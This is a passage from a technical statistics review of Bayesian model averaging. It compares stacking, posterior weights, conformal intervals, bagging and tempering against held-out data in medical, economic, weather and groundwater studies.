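A stacking weight of 0.7 means that the combined forecast scored best on withheld data when that model supplied 70% of the mixture, not that the model has a 70% probability of being true. Yao and colleagues give an example with 3,020 households in Bangladesh, each deciding whether to switch from a well contaminated with arsenic to a safer one. Stacking gave most of the weight to a flexible curve and 0.09 to a simple logistic regression, which is a special case of the flexible model. The 0.09 makes little sense as a measure of which model is true, because the flexible model is true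 whenever the simple one is. The flexible curve dips at short distances, implying that households become less willing to switch as the safe well gets farther away, and then more willing again. Giving the simple model a small weight is a useful correction because it flattens that dip.

Very different weights can also produce nearly the same forecast. In the 16-regression simulation, one regression had an average weight of 0.18 under BIC and 0.08 under stacking, and another had 0.01 under BIC and 0.07 under stacking. The errors of the two combined forecasts differed by half a percent. When two candidates make the same forecasts, any division of weight between them gives the same score.

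Stacking can also put nearly all the weight on one model. On records of where a species of eel lives in New Zealand, Dormann and colleagues found that it gave a weight of 1.000 to one of six models, a random forest (an average of many decision trees). On 500 test records, the stacked forecast had a log likelihood of −186.8, slightly worse than the −184.9 of an equal-weight average. The spread computed from the stacking weights would have been zero, even though the other five models made different forecasts.

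Ferreira used the gap between the two kinds of weight to find faults in a model. A model with a posterior weight near one but a much smaller stacking weight is probably the candidate nearest the true process, but it misses something that another candidate captures. Plotting each model's log scores observation by observation can show where the leading model fails, for instance on outliers or in periods when another model predicts better. The comparison can only reveal faults that some other candidate avoids. With a true mean of 42 and candidates up to 8, for example, both methods end up giving the same curve a weight of one, so there is no gap.

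## Tests against held-out data

The true process behind real data is unknown, but a forecaster can withhold some of the data, fit the models to the rest, and compare the forecasts with the withheld outcomes. The benchmark comparisons by Domingos and by Monteith and colleagues used this method, but they measured only classification accuracy. Judging BMA as a measure of uncertainty also requires checking its probabilities and intervals against the withheld outcomes.

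### Scoring forecasts of withheld cases

Sroka, Lee and colleagues (2006), in *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging*, describe the usual design. The analyst splits the data at random into a training half and a test half, and uses only the training half to compute the posterior weights and fit each model. The averaged forecast then gets the score

$$\sum_{d \,\in\, \text{test}} \log \sum_k w_k\, p(d \mid M_k, D_{\text{train}}) ,$$

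which is its log score summed over the test cases. The analyst computes the same sum for a single model chosen by a standard method and compares the two. Many papers put a minus sign in front, so that lower is better. The scores below have the sign that makes higher better.

If outcomes come from the averaged distribution, no forecast has a higher expected log score than BMA's, because the expected difference between BMA's score and any other forecast's is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which cannot be negative. This result assumes that the true model is in the set and that the priors are right. Without those assumptions, the only guarantee is that the averaged forecast scores at least as well as the weighted average of the models' own scores. In the recession example, if the recession comes, the averaged forecast scores −1.02 and the weighted average of the models' scores is −1.17, but model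 C alone scores −0.11. A held-out test shows whether BMA beats the particular model that an analyst would otherwise have used.

In *Calibrated probabilistic mesoscale forecasting with ensembles via Bayesian model averaging*, Raftery, Balabdaoui and Gneiting (2004) judge intervals by their calibration and sharpness. A forecast is calibrated if, in the long run, its 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. A weather forecast is sharp if it is more concentrated than one based only on past climate. Sharpness matters because a forecaster could be perfectly calibrated by giving the same wide range every day, but the forecasts would not be useful.

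Coverage is hard to measure on a small test set. If the true coverage is 90%, the measured figure has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points with 109 test cases and 0.9 points with 1,000.

### Liver disease, strokes and body fat

Hoeting and colleagues report that BMA predicted withheld data better in their tutorial's examples. One example uses data from a Mayo Clinic trial, run from 1974 to 1984, of a drug for primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. Of the trial's 312 patients, 304 had complete records, and 123 of those died during the study. The 15 candidate variables gave 32,768 possible regressions.

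The regressions are Cox proportional hazards models, in which a patient's variables multiply a death rate common to all patients. The models leave that common rate unspecified, so they give no probability for the date of a death. The researchers therefore used a partial predictive score. For each death in the test half, the model assigns every patient still under observation a probability of being the one who died, in proportion to their estimated risk. The score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities assigned to the patients who died. Each half of the data contained 61 deaths.

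| Forecast | Partial predictive score | Patients it put in the high-risk group | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMA | −217.1 | 53 | 43 (81%) |
| Regression chosen by stepwise selection | −220.7 | 57 | 43 (75%) |
| Regression with the largest posterior weight | −221.6 | 64 | 46 (72%) |

BMA's lead of 3.6 over stepwise selection is 0.059 per death, so BMA typically raised the chance given to the patient who died by 6%, from about 2.7% to 2.8%. Both methods put the same number of deaths in the high-risk group, and the gap between 81% and 75% comes from four survivors.

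Draper, in a comment published with the tutorial, gave standard errors of 5 and 6 points for those two percentages and called the result "hardly a rousing victory for BMA". He thought the difference would probably be statistically significant if the test were repeated over many random splits, but not large in practice. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Survival Analysis Improves Predictive Performance*, which also starts from the Mayo trial, is more favourable and describes the gains in its two examples as possibly useful to clinicians.

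These data were a good opportunity for BMA because the weight was dispersed across many models. On the full data set, the leading regression had a weight of 0.17 and the top ten together had 0.62, which implies an effective number of models between about 15 and 19. The modest gain in the table therefore comes from a case in which the spread of predictions was not close to zero.

*Bayesian Model Averaging in Proportional Hazard Models* (Volinsky et al., 1997) introduced the partial predictive score for an analysis of strokes among people aged 65 and over in the Cardiovascular Health Study. BMA predicted better than standard selection methods and was better at identifying who was at high risk.

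In studies where most participants never have the event, it is unclear whether $n$ in the BIC penalty should be the number of people or the number of events. In the cohort's first report on strokes, 188 of its 5,201 members had had one in a little over three years. The penalty for each extra variable divides a regression's weight by 72 if $n$ is the number of people and by 14 if it is the number of strokes. *Bayesian Information Criterion for Censored Survival Models* argues for counting events and shows that doing so improved the prediction of stroke risk in this cohort. The two versions of BIC imply different priors, so the marginal likelihood could not have settled the choice between them, but withheld data can show which prior gives better forecasts.

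Hoeting and colleagues also tested coverage on body measurements of 251 men. They predicted body fat percentage from 13 simple measurements, which allow 8,192 possible regressions. The weight was again spread across many regressions, with 0.14 on the leading one and 0.57 on the top ten combined. Three standard selection methods all chose the same eight measurements. The 90% intervals from that regression contained the true values for fewer than 90% of the 109 withheld men, and BMA's coverage was better.

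Draper then tried the simplest alternative, one regression with all 13 measurements. Its 90% intervals covered 86.4% of the withheld men, with a standard error of 3.3 points. That was better than any of the selection methods but no better than BMA. Model uncertainty isn't needed to explain the remaining shortfall. Fitting 14 coefficients to 142 men makes the estimated noise variance about a tenth too small, and errors in the coefficients add about a tenth to the variance of new forecasts. A nominal 90% interval that ignores both effects covers about 86%.

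To check whether more data would close the gap, Draper simulated a data set ten times as large with the same averages and correlations. Coverage on the withheld cases was then 89.2%, with a standard error of 0.9. The only simple sign he knew of that BMA would bring large gains was a low ratio of observations to predictors. On this account, BMA helps most when there are too few data to estimate one large regression well, which is also when the weights are least likely to have concentrated.

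### Economic forecasts and equal weights

Long before BMA became practical, economists had noticed that averaging several macroeconomic forecasts tends to beat the individual forecasts. Steel quotes the economist Hal Varian, who remarked that econometricians rarely used this outside the BMA literature. Varian's best-known example is the competition Netflix began in 2006, which offered a million dollars for the largest improvement to its film recommendations. The winning entry blended at least 800 models, and a blend of the best and second-best entries was better than either. This is good evidence for combining models, but the contestants did not weight their models by posterior probability.

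Amisano and Geweke compared equal weights with those from Bayesian model averaging (BMA). They forecast the US economy with three models: a dynamic factor model, which summarises many series by a few common movements; a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model, which derives those movements from the decisions of households and firms; and a vector autoregression, which predicts each series from the recent past of all of them. Pooling the three forecasts with equal weights raised the probability given to the actual outcomes by much more than BMA did.

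With decades of data on several series, BMA can easily put most of its weight on one of the three models. Equal weights keep all three, and their errors can offset one another. Equal weights are a poor choice when many of the models are bad, as in the 16-regression simulation by Dormann and colleagues. But when experts built each of the three models to forecast the same economy, there may be little to gain from estimating the weights.

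Exchange rates show why the comparison should include a simple forecast. In 1983 Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff found that none of the exchange-rate models they tried forecast better than a random walk, which predicts that tomorrow's rate will equal today's. Later claims to have beaten the random walk often depended on which years were in the sample. BMA could therefore outperform every selected model of exchange rates and still be less accurate than a forecast of no change.

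### Weather ensembles

Weather services run a forecasting model several times from slightly different starting conditions, or run several models, and call the resulting set of forecasts an ensemble. *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* (Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues, 2005) starts from two common features of ensembles. Errors tend to be larger when the members disagree more, so the spread gives some indication of the likely error. But ensembles are also underdispersive, meaning that the members differ too little to account for the size of the actual errors.

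Their method keeps the first feature and corrects the second. Let member $k$ forecast a temperature $f_k$ for tomorrow.

1. For each member, the forecaster regresses the temperatures observed in recent weeks on that member's forecasts. The corrected forecast is $a_k + b_k f_k$. If a member has been two degrees too cold every day, this step removes the bias.
2. The forecaster places a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ around each corrected forecast and averages the curves:

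$$p(y) = \sum_k w_k\, N\big(y;\; a_k + b_k f_k,\; \sigma^2\big) .$$

3. The forecaster chooses the weights $w_k$ and $\sigma$ that make the observed temperatures in the training window most probable. An algorithm does this in rounds. Given trial values, it works out for each past day how probable it is that each member's curve produced the observation. It then sets each weight to that member's average probability, sets $\sigma^2$ to the average squared error weighted by the same probabilities, and repeats until the values settle.
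4. The next day, the forecaster drops the oldest day from the window, adds the newest, and fits everything again.

In *Calibrating Multimodel Forecast Ensembles with Exchangeable and Missing Members*, Fraley, Raftery and Gneiting describe the weights as reflecting the members' relative skill over the training period. Although the method is called Bayesian model averaging, the weights are not posterior probabilities that a member is the true model. Posterior weights assume that one model produced the whole record, while step 3 allows a different member to be closest each day. Two members that are each closest half the time keep weights of one half however long the window is. Like stacking, the procedure chooses weights for the log score of the combination, but it scores the same days it uses for the fit.

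The variance still has a within part, $\sigma^2$, and a between part, the spread of the corrected forecasts, but here the forecaster fits the within part to actual errors. Suppose three equally weighted members forecast 10, 11 and 12 degrees, a variance of 0.67, and their average has typically missed by 3 degrees in recent weeks. The fitted $\sigma^2$ is then near 8.3 and the total variance about 9. This gives a 90% interval of about 6 to 16 degrees, compared with 9.7 to 12.3 from the spread alone. Because $\sigma^2$ includes errors that the members share, the interval can be well calibrated even when the members agree.

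Raftery and colleagues tested Bayesian model averaging on two-day forecasts of surface temperature in the Pacific Northwest in the first half of 2000. The averaged forecasts were much better calibrated than the raw ensemble, and their 90% intervals were on average 66% shorter than intervals based on past climate. The typical error of the averaged mean was 7% smaller than that of the best single member.

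In *Calibrated Surface Temperature Forecasts from the Canadian Ensemble Prediction System* (2007), Wilson, Beauregard and colleagues applied the method to a 16-member ensemble for a year. They tried training windows of 25 to 80 days and always tested the fit on the next day's forecasts. Windows of about 40 days calibrated the width of the predictive distributions well.

### Sixteen weights from a few weeks of weather

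Stephen Jewson criticised the method early, in *Probabilistic forecasting of temperature* (2004). He noted its similarity to an older technique, kernel regression, and argued that flaws in the way it was applied would leave both the mean and the uncertainty less well calibrated than they could be. In the formula, $\sigma$ is the same every day in the window, so the variance can change from day to day only by as much as the spread does. If the real errors on days of strong disagreement are twice as variable as the spread implies, the formula has no factor to scale the spread up.

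Hamill (2007), in *Comments on "Calibrated Surface Temperature Forecasts from the Canadian Ensemble Prediction System"*, argues that the algorithm can overfit when it is trained on a few weeks of data for 16 ensemble members. It can then give some members large weights and others almost none because of chance events in those weeks.

A short training window can give very unequal weights to two members that deserve equal weight. Suppose their forecasts typically differ by half of $\sigma$. With 40 independent days of data, the fitted weight of the first member has a standard error of about 0.33, so it falls below 0.1 or above 0.9 in roughly one window out of five. With 4,000 days, the standard error is 0.03. Adding nearby weather stations provides less extra information than their number suggests, because their forecast errors tend to occur on the same days.

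Overfitted weights also make the spread unreliable. When the fit happens to give one of the two members nearly all the weight, the spread almost disappears, although the members disagree as much as before. The larger $\sigma$ makes up for this on average over the window, but the forecast no longer widens on the days when the members disagree.

One way to cope with limited training data is to estimate fewer weights. Fraley and colleagues adapt Bayesian model averaging to ensembles with exchangeable members, which differ only by random perturbations, by giving those members a single shared weight. Another way is to use a longer record. Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker (2008) used archives of forecasts for past dates, all made with the same version of a weather model. They found that short-range temperature forecasts could be calibrated without a large training set, but that longer-range temperature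 forecasts and rainfall forecasts benefited from one. They also found that a 1998 model had more skill after calibration than the raw output of a 2005 model from another centre. When both were calibrated, the newer model was again well ahead, and a combination of the two did better than either.

### Intervals with guaranteed coverage

The weather method gets its coverage from recent errors rather than from disagreement. Conformal prediction does something similar for almost any model, with a proof of coverage. To decide whether a value $y$ belongs in an 80% interval for a new case, the analyst adds the case to the data as if $y$ had been observed. The analyst then uses the model to score how well each case fits, including the new one, for example by the probability density of its outcome. If the new case ranks among the worst-fitting 20%, the analyst excludes $y$, and the interval consists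 of the values that remain.

The proof requires that the cases be exchangeable, meaning that the new one could equally well have come anywhere in the sequence. The true outcome is then equally likely to have any rank, so the interval contains it at least 80% of the time even if the model is wrong, though a bad model makes the interval wider.

Bhagwat, Jiang and Kong (2025), in *CBMA*, use BMA's averaged density as the score. They show that the weights can take the added case into account without a new fit for every trial value of $y$, by multiplying each model's old weight by the density that the model gave to the trial value and then rescaling. If the true model is in the set, the intervals approach the shortest possible average length as the sample grows. If it is not, the weight goes to the nearest model, as usual, and the spread can be zero while every model is wrong, but the coverage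 guarantee still holds.

Their most informative simulation has 11 nested regressions, none of them correct. The noise grows with the input $x$, while every regression assumes that it is constant. With 60 training cases, 40 test cases and 50 repetitions, the results were:

| Method | Coverage (target 80%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Largest regression | 83.0% | 3.04 |
| BMA | 83.1% | 3.12 |
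| Largest regression with conformal prediction | 80.0% | 2.69 |
| BMA with conformal prediction | 79.2% | 2.63 |

Plain BMA did no better than the largest regression. The conformal step shortened the intervals by 11% for the single regression and 16% for BMA. Averaging on top of the conformal step shortened the intervals by a further 2%. Coverage was then slightly below the target, but within its standard error of 1.3 points.

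The coverage figures are averages over all inputs, and in this simulation coverage varies widely with the input $x$. The noise at $x$ has a standard deviation of about $x$. An interval of length 2.63 centred on the right value covers nearly every outcome at $x = 0.1$, 81% at $x = 1$, and only 34% at $x = 3$. About one case in twenty has an $x$ above 3. The conformal guarantee still holds because high coverage at small $x$ offsets low coverage at large $x$, but the average would badly mislead a user who mainly cares about large $x$.

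Bhagwat and colleagues also tested real data on house values in 20,640 Californian districts. They drew samples of 50, 100 or 150 districts and averaged four regressions with two predictors each. Over 50 random splits, the ordinary Bayesian intervals covered more than the intended 80% in nearly every case, while the conformal intervals covered close to 80%. At 150 districts the conformal BMA intervals were the shortest. Combining the four models' conformal intervals by majority vote gave intervals 8% to 15% longer.

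### Averaged fuzzy regressions

Xiao's study of regressions built from local linear rules provides a cleaner test of what averaging adds. Five rules give 32 combinations to average over. Xiao compared the average over these combinations with a Bayesian regression that always keeps all five rules, so the two differ mainly in whether they treat the choice of rules as uncertain. Xiao also included a Gaussian process, a flexible method that predicts each case from similar ones, as an outside reference.

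The data were the heating and cooling loads of 768 simulated buildings and the strength of 1,030 concrete samples. Xiao randomly split the data 30 times, each time using 80% for training and 20% for testing. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals, followed by their average width.

| Target | Averaged over rules | All five rules, no averaging | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating load | 94.0%, width 8.18 | 94.0%, width 8.16 | 93.1%, width 1.75 |
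| Cooling load | 93.4%, width 10.30 | 93.2%, width 10.27 | 93.8%, width 5.18 |
| Concrete strength | 93.8%, width 29.15 | 93.8%, width 28.94 | 93.9%, width 20.46 |

All the methods came close to 95% coverage, and averaging made almost no difference to coverage or interval width. The sampler kept 70% to 80% of the rules on average, but the choice of rules had little effect on the forecasts. The Gaussian process reached about the same coverage on heating loads with intervals less than a quarter as wide. Checking coverage alone would not have revealed that a model outside the averaged set could predict far more precisely.

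Xiao's second test used hourly electricity readings from 158 real buildings at 17 sites. Xiao trained the models on readings from 2016 and the first half of 2017, then tested their forecasts of the next hour's use on 47,400 readings from the second half of 2017. As with exchange rates, the simplest forecast, that the next hour will equal the last, was hard to beat. Its typical error was 27.7, compared with 29.5 for the averaged regressions.

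The averaged regressions' 90% intervals covered 98% of the readings, with an average width of 118. Without averaging, the coverage was the same and the average width was 116. Conformal intervals around a simple linear regression covered 90.1%, with a width of 31. The errors suggest why the averaged regressions' intervals were so wide. Their root-mean-square error was 29.5, but their mean absolute error was only 9.4, compared with about 24 if the errors had been normally distributed. Most readings were therefore easy to predict and a few were very hard, but the model assumes the same noise variance for all of them. A variance large enough for the hard readings makes the intervals far too wide for the rest. Averaging over rules can't correct this, because every combination of rules makes the same assumption.

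On a sample of 3,000 records with many more predictors, Xiao found that the averaged rules and the full regression both had 92.1% coverage. The averaged rules gave wider intervals (59.9 against 52.9) and less accurate forecasts. Xiao concludes that averaging had no demonstrated advantage in accuracy or calibration in these settings.

### When the next case is unlike the withheld ones

A random split makes the withheld cases resemble the training cases. The men in the body-fat test came from the same group as those in the training set, and the withheld Californian districts came from the same census as the training districts. The conformal proof explicitly assumes this resemblance. Good coverage under such a split is evidence of good coverage on further cases drawn in the same way.

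Tests that forecast later dates from earlier data are harder, and they show some of the problems that changing conditions cause. Wilson and colleagues found that correcting each member by a full regression worked well for most of the year but left some bias in spring and autumn, when the past weeks used for fitting come from a different season than the one being forecast. Xiao also withheld whole sites, in five groups, and tested the unaveraged regression on them. The typical error ranged from 10 to 77 across groups, and the coverage of the 90% intervals from 94.7% to 99.8%. The model still had recent readings from each withheld site, so this was a weaker test than forecasting for a building with no history.

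Held-out tests help even less when a forecaster needs a prediction outside the range of the data. Suppose the true cost is $10x + 0.2x^2$, with noise of standard deviation 5, and every available case has $x$ between 0 and 5. In that range, the best straight line is never more than 0.83 from the true curve. On 1,000 held-out cases, the total log scores of a fitted line and a fitted curve would differ by two or three units, about as much as chance alone produces, and the 90% intervals of both would cover close to 90% of cases. At $x = 30$, the best line and the true curve are about 150 apart. If both models still have some weight, the spread there will be large, which is a useful warning. But no held-out case is near 30, so the test cannot show whether the interval there is wide enough.

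## Published analyses in which one model took nearly all the weight

Most of the held-out tests used large sets of overlapping regressions, and the weight was divided among many of them. Economists, neuroscientists and hydrologists often compare a handful of elaborate models instead, and one model often gets a weight of 0.99 or more. The spread of predictions is then close to zero. Researchers can use the data they already have to check whether a slightly different sample would have given the weight to another model.

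### Resampling the data

The check uses the bootstrap. A computer draws observations at random from the data set, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new data set of the same size. Some observations appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all. The analyst computes the weights on the new data set as if it were the real one, and repeats the whole process hundreds or thousands of times.

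Suppose 1,000 tosses of a fair coin give 520 heads, and the two models set the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. The log Bayes factor is 16.2 in favour of 0.6, which gives that model a weight of 0.9999999, or odds of about ten million to one. In the resampled data sets, the number of heads varies around 520 with a standard deviation of about 16. The 0.6 model gets more than 99% of the weight in 82% of them, but the 0.4 model gets more than 99% in 5%.

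The bootstrap measures only how far chance could have moved the result. It can't show which model is nearer the truth, because the resampled log Bayes factors centre on the original one. Here the two models are equally wrong, yet 0.6 still comes out ahead most of the time.

### Nine models of the economy

Oelrich and colleagues, whose regression theorem describes when weights are likely to be overconfident, re-analysed two well-known studies. In the first, published in 2007, Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters presented a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model of the American economy. It explains seven macroeconomic series through seven kinds of shock, such as changes in technology. Most models of this type in practical use are based on it.

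Smets and Wouters compared their base model with eight variants, each fixing a parameter that the base model estimates. One variant, M3, had a weight of 0.99, the base model had 0.01, and the other seven variants had 0.00. The effective number of models was 1.02.

Economic observations depend on those just before them, so drawing single quarters at random would destroy the patterns that the models are meant to explain. Oelrich and colleagues therefore built 1,000 samples from blocks of consecutive observations, treating the end of the series as joined to its start. In 35% of the samples one model had a weight above 0.99, and five different models did so in at least one sample. Another variant, M7, had a weight above 0.9 in a large share of the samples, and the base model did in a smaller but noticeable share.

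Some of this variation may come from the resampling itself, since each join between blocks breaks the dynamics. Even so, the original weight of 0.99 is hard to read as near-certainty about M3. Smets and Wouters apparently did not treat it that way either, since they used the base model for the rest of their article without commenting on the weights.

The weights are surprisingly unstable given how similar the nine models look. Oelrich and colleagues point out that with several outcomes, small differences between models matter a great deal if they affect a combination of series that varies more than the models assume.

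### Where speech enters the brain

The second study, by Alexander Leff and colleagues, used brain scans of people listening to intelligible speech to investigate where the signal from the ears enters a network of three regions in the left side of the brain. Region P is towards the back of the temporal lobe, A is towards the front of it, and F is in the frontal lobe. The models describe how activity in each region affects activity in the others. To get the weight of an entry point, the researchers added up the weights of all the models that share it, whatever connections they assume between regions. P alone had a weight of 1.00, and the six other possibilities had 0.00.

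Oelrich and colleagues found that one participant's data duplicated another's. Removing the duplicate left 25 people and the same weights to two decimals. They then resampled the data 10,000 times, by person rather than by scan, because scans of one person are not independent. Most samples strongly favoured P, a noticeable share gave conclusive evidence for A, and few fell in between. A new group of 25 people would therefore probably also give a confident answer, but possibly the opposite one.

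Resampling doesn't always overturn a result. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) compares accounts of how people perceive probabilities, using data from 26 people. In more than 98% of 10,000 resamples of the participants, the preferred model scored better than each rival. The comparison used log scores on withheld data instead of posterior weights and included an interval for each difference in score. These figures show that the ranking is stable, which a weight of 1.00 alone would not have established.

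### Uranium in groundwater

Hydrologists who predict how contaminants move underground usually have several conceptual models, or different accounts of the rock layers, boundaries and chemical reactions at a site. Many weight these models by maximum likelihood Bayesian model averaging, which Shlomo Neuman proposed in 2003. The method finds each model's best-fitting parameter values and computes its weight from a criterion such as BIC. The best model often receives close to 100% of the weight, which the hydrologists themselves think the data don't justify.

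Lu, Ye and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of error covariance structure on estimation of model averaging weights*, traced this concentration of weight to assumptions about the errors. The usual calculation counts only measurement error and treats each error as independent of the others. But a model's simplifications also cause errors, which are larger and tend to persist from one measurement to the next.

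Both mistakes inflate the evidence. Suppose there are 120 measurements of a concentration on a scale from 0 to 1, and the instruments have an error of 0.001. One model misses every measurement by 0.0200 and another by 0.0201. If the analyst treats the errors as independent with a standard deviation of 0.001, the first model leads by 240 log units and gets nearly all the weight. If the analyst instead sets the standard deviation to 0.02, the size of the actual misses, the lead falls to 0.6 log units and the first model's weight to 0.65.

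Correlation between errors weakens the evidence further. If each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before it, 120 measurements provide about as much information about a slowly varying difference between two models as six independent ones would. A lead of 10 log units would shrink to about 0.5.

The remedy of Lu and colleagues has two stages. The hydrologist first fits each conceptual model as usual, then uses a time-series model to describe how each residual, the gap between the model and the data, depends on earlier ones. The hydrologist fits the conceptual model again using this description of the errors, and repeats the process until the estimates stop changing.

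*Effects of Temporal Error Correlation on Quantification of Predictive Uncertainty* describes a test on synthetic data of four models of the reactions by which uranium attaches to mineral surfaces. The researchers calibrated the models on 120 simulated measurements from three laboratory experiments and predicted a fourth. Two of the models, C3 and C4, had no weight under either treatment of the errors.

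| | Independent measurement errors | Correlated total errors |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of C5 and C6 | 100% and 0% | 72.4% and 27.6% |
| Effective number of models | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals, C5 alone | 25.0% | 43.3% |
| Coverage of 95% intervals, C6 alone | 15.0% | 43.3% |
| Coverage of 95% intervals, average | 25.0% | 100% |

Better error estimates raised C5's coverage from 25% to 43%. The rest of the improvement came from averaging, because the predictions of C5 and C6 differed and the spread between them now counted. This is the clearest case in which evening out the weights restored a useful spread. However, the 100% coverage is much weaker evidence than it would be for independent cases, because it comes from a single predicted curve whose points tend to be right or wrong together. On data from real uranium experiments, the same method again removed the 100% weight and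 improved the predictions of both the single models and the average.

The method needs measurements in a sequence, though Lu and colleagues expect that geostatistical methods could extend it to measurements spread over an area. It also estimates the error structure from the residuals of a model that may be wrong. *Effect of correlated observation error on parameters, predictions, and uncertainty* (2013) shows, for a case with one parameter and two observations, that leaving out the correlation can either raise or lower the estimated variance, so ignoring correlation doesn't always make intervals too narrow.

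Hydrologists also adjust the candidate set. In *Maximum likelihood Bayesian model averaging and its predictive analysis*, Curtis, Lu and Ye (2015) tested 27 models based on a former uranium mill site in Colorado. Averaging worked best when the models had distinct structures and made diverse predictions, so they kept only distinct models or gave similar ones smaller prior probabilities. Both methods stop near copies from taking too large a share of the weight, but they can also make the weights less stable. Oelrich and colleagues found that a few models far apart are the most likely to produce overconfident weights. Both methods therefore work best with a realistic description of the errors.

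### A stable winner that fits badly

A model that ranks first in every resample may still be wrong. *Ranking Competing geologic interpretations via foundation-model-assisted generative hydrologic inversion* (2026) compares an original and a revised conceptual model of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a nuclear waste repository in New Mexico. The comparison uses 100 runs, one with the measured water levels and 99 with slightly perturbed versions of them. Every error from the revised model was smaller than every error from the original.

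The revised model's typical error was 7.6 times the assumed measurement noise, and the original model's was 8.6 times. The study did not compute posterior weights. With independent errors of the assumed size, each measurement would have added about 8 log units to the revised model's lead, so a single measurement would have given it a weight of 0.9997. Neither model fits the water levels to within the noise, and the size of this misfit is a better guide to the likely error than the models' ranking.

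### Averaging the weights over resamples

The averaged weights that Huggins and Miller propose, a method known as posterior bagging, come from the same bootstrap. With $B$ resampled data sets $D^*_1, \dots, D^*_B$, they are

$$w_k^{\text{bag}} = \frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B} p(M_k \mid D^*_b) .$$

If the original data favoured a model by luck, some resamples favour its rival, and the average reflects that. With full-size resamples, the bagged weight of either of two equally wrong models is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so Huggins and Miller prefer smaller ones. For $n$ observations they suggest $n^{0.95}$ draws as a default, or $n^{0.75}$ if the models fit badly and there is plenty of data. The coin with 520 heads in 1,000 tosses shows the effect:

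| Weights | Weight of the 0.6 model | Averaged chance of heads | Spread | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9999999 | 0.60 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Bagged, 1,000 draws each | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Bagged, 178 draws each ($n^{0.75}$) | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

Bagging improves the forecast and restores some spread, but the spread doesn't equal the squared error in any row. A bagged weight of 0.90 is roughly the share of resamples in which the model gets the most weight. It is not the probability that the model is true given the data, so the argument that the spread equals the expected squared error doesn't apply.

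The best evidence for bagging comes from Huggins and Miller's study of evolutionary trees, which analysed DNA from 13 whale species and the hippopotamus with five models of how sequences change. For each model, they found the smallest set of trees with 99% of the posterior probability, then measured how much of this probability each pair of models shared. With ordinary posteriors, the simplest model shared at most 0.2% with any other, so the choice of model changed the conclusion about the tree. With bagging, every pair overlapped, typically by 30% to 50%. When one model analysed two halves of the same DNA, the two ordinary posteriors also often contradicted each other, while the bagged ones mostly overlapped by 21% to 56%.

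Huggins and Miller checked whether the overlap came from spreading probability over too many trees. The most flexible DNA model had narrowed the choice to two trees, and four of the five bagged posteriors still gave both substantial probability. Because the true whale tree is unknown, the test shows that bagging makes the answers more consistent but gives less evidence about whether they are correct.

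Bagging usually takes about 100 times as much computation, although the runs can be done in parallel. For the nine economic models, 1,000 resamples require 9,000 model fits. Oelrich and colleagues suggested reweighting the simulated parameter values from one fit instead, but had not tested this. Huggins and Miller's theory covers only independent observations.

Bagging also loses some precision when a model is right. According to the formula in *Variational bagging* (2025), resamples as large as the original data set double the variance of a correct model's parameter estimates, which makes its intervals about 40% wider. The wider intervals sometimes improve coverage. *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (2026) applies bagging to a related method, which builds a posterior by simulating future data. In regressions that could drop variables, bagging raised coverage of the coefficients that mattered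 from 68% to 92% when the model was wrong, and from 83% to 91% when it was right. But in a regression that kept all 300 predictors with 250 observations, bagging nearly doubled interval length, and coverage of the coefficients that mattered fell from 74% to 71%.

Bagging doesn't reveal a bias that all the candidates share. For example, if the coin is fair and the two models put the probability of heads at 0.9 and 0.95, the 0.9 model wins in practically every resample.

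### Raising the likelihood to a power

Tempering raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$w_k^{(\eta)} \propto p(M_k)\int p(D\mid\theta_k,M_k)^{\eta}\,p(\theta_k\mid M_k)\,d\theta_k .$$

At $\eta = 1$ this is the ordinary weight, and at $\eta = 0$ the data have no influence. With ten times the original data, model A held 0.993 of the weight. A power of 0.1 multiplies the gaps in log marginal likelihood by about a tenth, which in effect discards nine tenths of the evidence and roughly restores the original weights and the spread of 71.

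Raising the likelihood to a fixed power below 1 only delays the concentration of weight on one model. With a fair coin and models at 0.4 and 0.6, a power of 0.1 makes the weights after 100,000 tosses vary across data sets as they would after 1,000 tosses with the full likelihood. One model then holds over 95% of the weight in 82% of data sets. Coarsened posteriors, a variant by Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson, avoid this by shrinking the power as data arrive. With a power of $100/(100+n)$, the data never count for more than 100 observations.

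The hard part is choosing the power. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, tries a series of values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and uses the earlier observations to forecast the next one. It scores each forecast by the log loss of the individual parameter values, averaged over the posterior, rather than by the log loss of their averaged forecast. A mixture of bad curves can therefore no longer get a good score by fitting the data better than any one of them.

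*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* compares ordinary Bayesian model averaging with SafeBayes on nested regressions with up to 50 predictors, of which only the first four mattered. In one version the regressions were correct. In the other they were wrong because half the data points were exactly zero. Ordinary averaging did very well in the first version and very badly in the second, where it took longer to recover when 100 predictors were allowed. SafeBayes did far better in the second version and slightly worse in the first. Grünwald and van Ommen call their wrong-model setup "evilly chosen" and say that ordinary averaging is fine for anyone who cares only about the log score. Grünwald and de Heide (2018) cite work by de Heide on several real data sets with a similar problem.

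McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, object that tempering barely affects forecasts once the sample is moderately large. For normally distributed data with a known variance of 1 and a flat prior, the forecast variance is $1 + 1/(\eta n)$, where $\eta$ is the power and $n$ is the sample size. With 1,000 observations, cutting the power from 1 to 0.1 raises the variance only from 1.001 to 1.010. They prove a general version of this result that also holds when the model is wrong. If the best-fitting version of a model has the wrong amount of noise, so does the tempered forecast. Choosing the power by leave-one-out forecasts is also unreliable, because many values score almost equally well.

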